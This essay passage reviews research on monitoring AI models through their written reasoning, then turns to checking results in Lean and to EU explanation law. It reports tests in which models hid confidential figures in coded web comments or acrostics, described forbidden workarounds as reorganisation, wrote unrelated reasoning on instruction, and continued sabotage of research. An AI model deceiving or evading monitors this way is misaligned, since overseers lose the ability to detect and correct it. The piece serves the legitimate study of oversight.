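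When the monitor saw only the task and the written reasoning, its average score was lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths. This was mainly because Astra writes less, and more often writes little or nothing. The gap narrowed for longer texts but remained in two sets of tests where a planted change affected Astra's answers, but the text gave what looked like an independent reason for them. Astra also described a forbidden workaround in some code as ordinary reorganisation, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more plainly that it was getting round a restriction.

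A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers mentioned the hint more often. In another test, both models secretly passed on confidential figures, and the monitor did better with Astra because Astra hid them less well. It put them in conspicuous coded comments on a web page, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

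OpenAI also measured how well models can control their written reasoning. In March 2026, it reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that they had little control. OpenAI considered this reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. By September, there was much less reason for reassurance. The figures below are for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

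| Model | Texts that followed an instruction about how to write the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

One instruction told the models to think about something else instead of reasoning about a question on an official's nickname. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A reviewer would learn nothing from that text about how Astra got the answer. But recalling a nickname takes little reasoning, so this isn't evidence that Astra can hide a long calculation.

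Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to evade them. OpenAI found that Astra respected security restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of sabotage tests, a monitor built for those tasks caught nearly every attempt when it had access to both the reasoning and the actions. That monitor was designed to miss as few attempts as possible, with little concern for false alarms, so it may not be practical for a company's everyday work.

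### Whether the decline will continue

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The researchers found that models do more without written reasoning if their initial training made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call both this control and the ability to work without written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

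Other measurements support the same conclusion. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, without writing any reasoning, models like GPT-5.5 can answer half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. That time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. According to OpenAI's system card, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that it may have increased about tenfold with Astra.

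Anthropic's results are harder to compare because the company published different measures. In April 2026, it placed Claude Mythos Preview partway through a task in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine some research, and tested what the model did next. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a later version of the model continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its actions were also much more likely to differ from its written reasoning.

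In a June system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and reasoned about how it would be graded, sometimes without putting this into words. The card, copied in *claude fable 5*, also describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic tried to use the model's activations to detect unwritten influences on its choices. An investigator with tools for reading activations examined records of staged tests, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

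This is one of the few cases where a developer has used a released model's internal activity to review its choices on a large scale. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. The 43% also depends on a judge's interpretation of the readings. A stronger test would remove the awareness and check whether the model chose differently, as Gurnee and colleagues did in the blackmail scenario.

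### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

Reviewers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. A reader can easily miss such a mistake in a long proof, and it may make everything after it wrong.

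Computers catch such mistakes better when the proof is in a language they can check. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in such a language. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every definition, statement and proof has an exact form. A small program at its core checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a proof has a plus where the argument needs a minus, a later step will no longer follow and Lean will reject the proof.

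Lean checks proofs without any information about their authors. It would accept the same proof from a mathematician, a neural network with unreadable weights or a program that typed symbols at random. The steps on the page have to support the theorem, even if the author came to believe it some other way. The causal test doesn't matter here, because an author's reasons for believing a theorem don't affect whether it is true.

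People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who overlooks this convention can prove a statement that looks right but means something else. A reviewer must also check that the author hasn't assumed the result, which is easier because Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof.

This is usually much less work than following the whole argument. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: if *n* is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy

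$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

The proof takes well over a hundred pages and uses mathematics that few people understand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof, that is, to translate it into a form a computer can check. To trust the result, a reader has to understand the one-line statement and its definitions and trust the checker, but doesn't need to follow the proof or know how the model translated it.

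Few other decisions allow this, because it requires an exact definition of a right answer and a way to check answers using only the information the checker has. No proof can establish that an applicant's payslip is genuine. A doctor may confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but sometimes has to choose a treatment before the result arrives. The reason for a loan refusal matters as well as the outcome.

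A lender can still move part of the decision out of the network. The model could extract an applicant's income and debts from their documents, and an ordinary program could refuse the loan if debts exceed half of income. A reviewer would only have to compare the two figures with the documents and redo the division. But the lender could no longer use the model's judgement about anything the rule leaves out.

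### What the law counts as an explanation

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the Court calls CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that CK might not be able to pay. CK asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving further details, partly because it considered them trade secrets.

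The Court ruled that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually used to get a result from their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

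By that standard, a lender couldn't satisfy an applicant by supplying a network's weights or a record of every multiplication in a forward pass, although both would be complete and accurate. The Court's reason is much the same as the reason for requiring steps to be about "the matter in hand" and readable by a person.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A lender could say, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly debts had been £800 instead of £1,200. The lender can check this by rerunning the model, without understanding its weights. But like similar tests of a model's stated reasons, this can miss another factor that influenced the decision, such as the applicant's district, if nobody thought to vary it.

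The word "actually" makes the ruling harder to satisfy, because a stated reason explains the procedure only if it affected the result. A language model can write a concise, intelligible reason for almost any refusal, whether or not that reason affected the result. The case was about a credit score, so the Court didn't consider how a company could show this for a language model.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds another right to an explanation in Article 86. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants, and it can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Someone affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they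 consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems include making a system's output clear enough for its users to interpret and allowing people to oversee the system effectively. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

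Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the postponement also affects the rules for classifying them. An applicant may therefore have difficulty relying on it before December 2027, though the GDPR right is available now if the decision was fully automated.

Once Article 86 clearly applies, a bank might explain that a model's score led to a refusal and that the applicant's debts were the main reason for the score. The bank can confirm from its records that staff relied on the score, but it would have to test the model to find out whether the debts were the main reason for the score.
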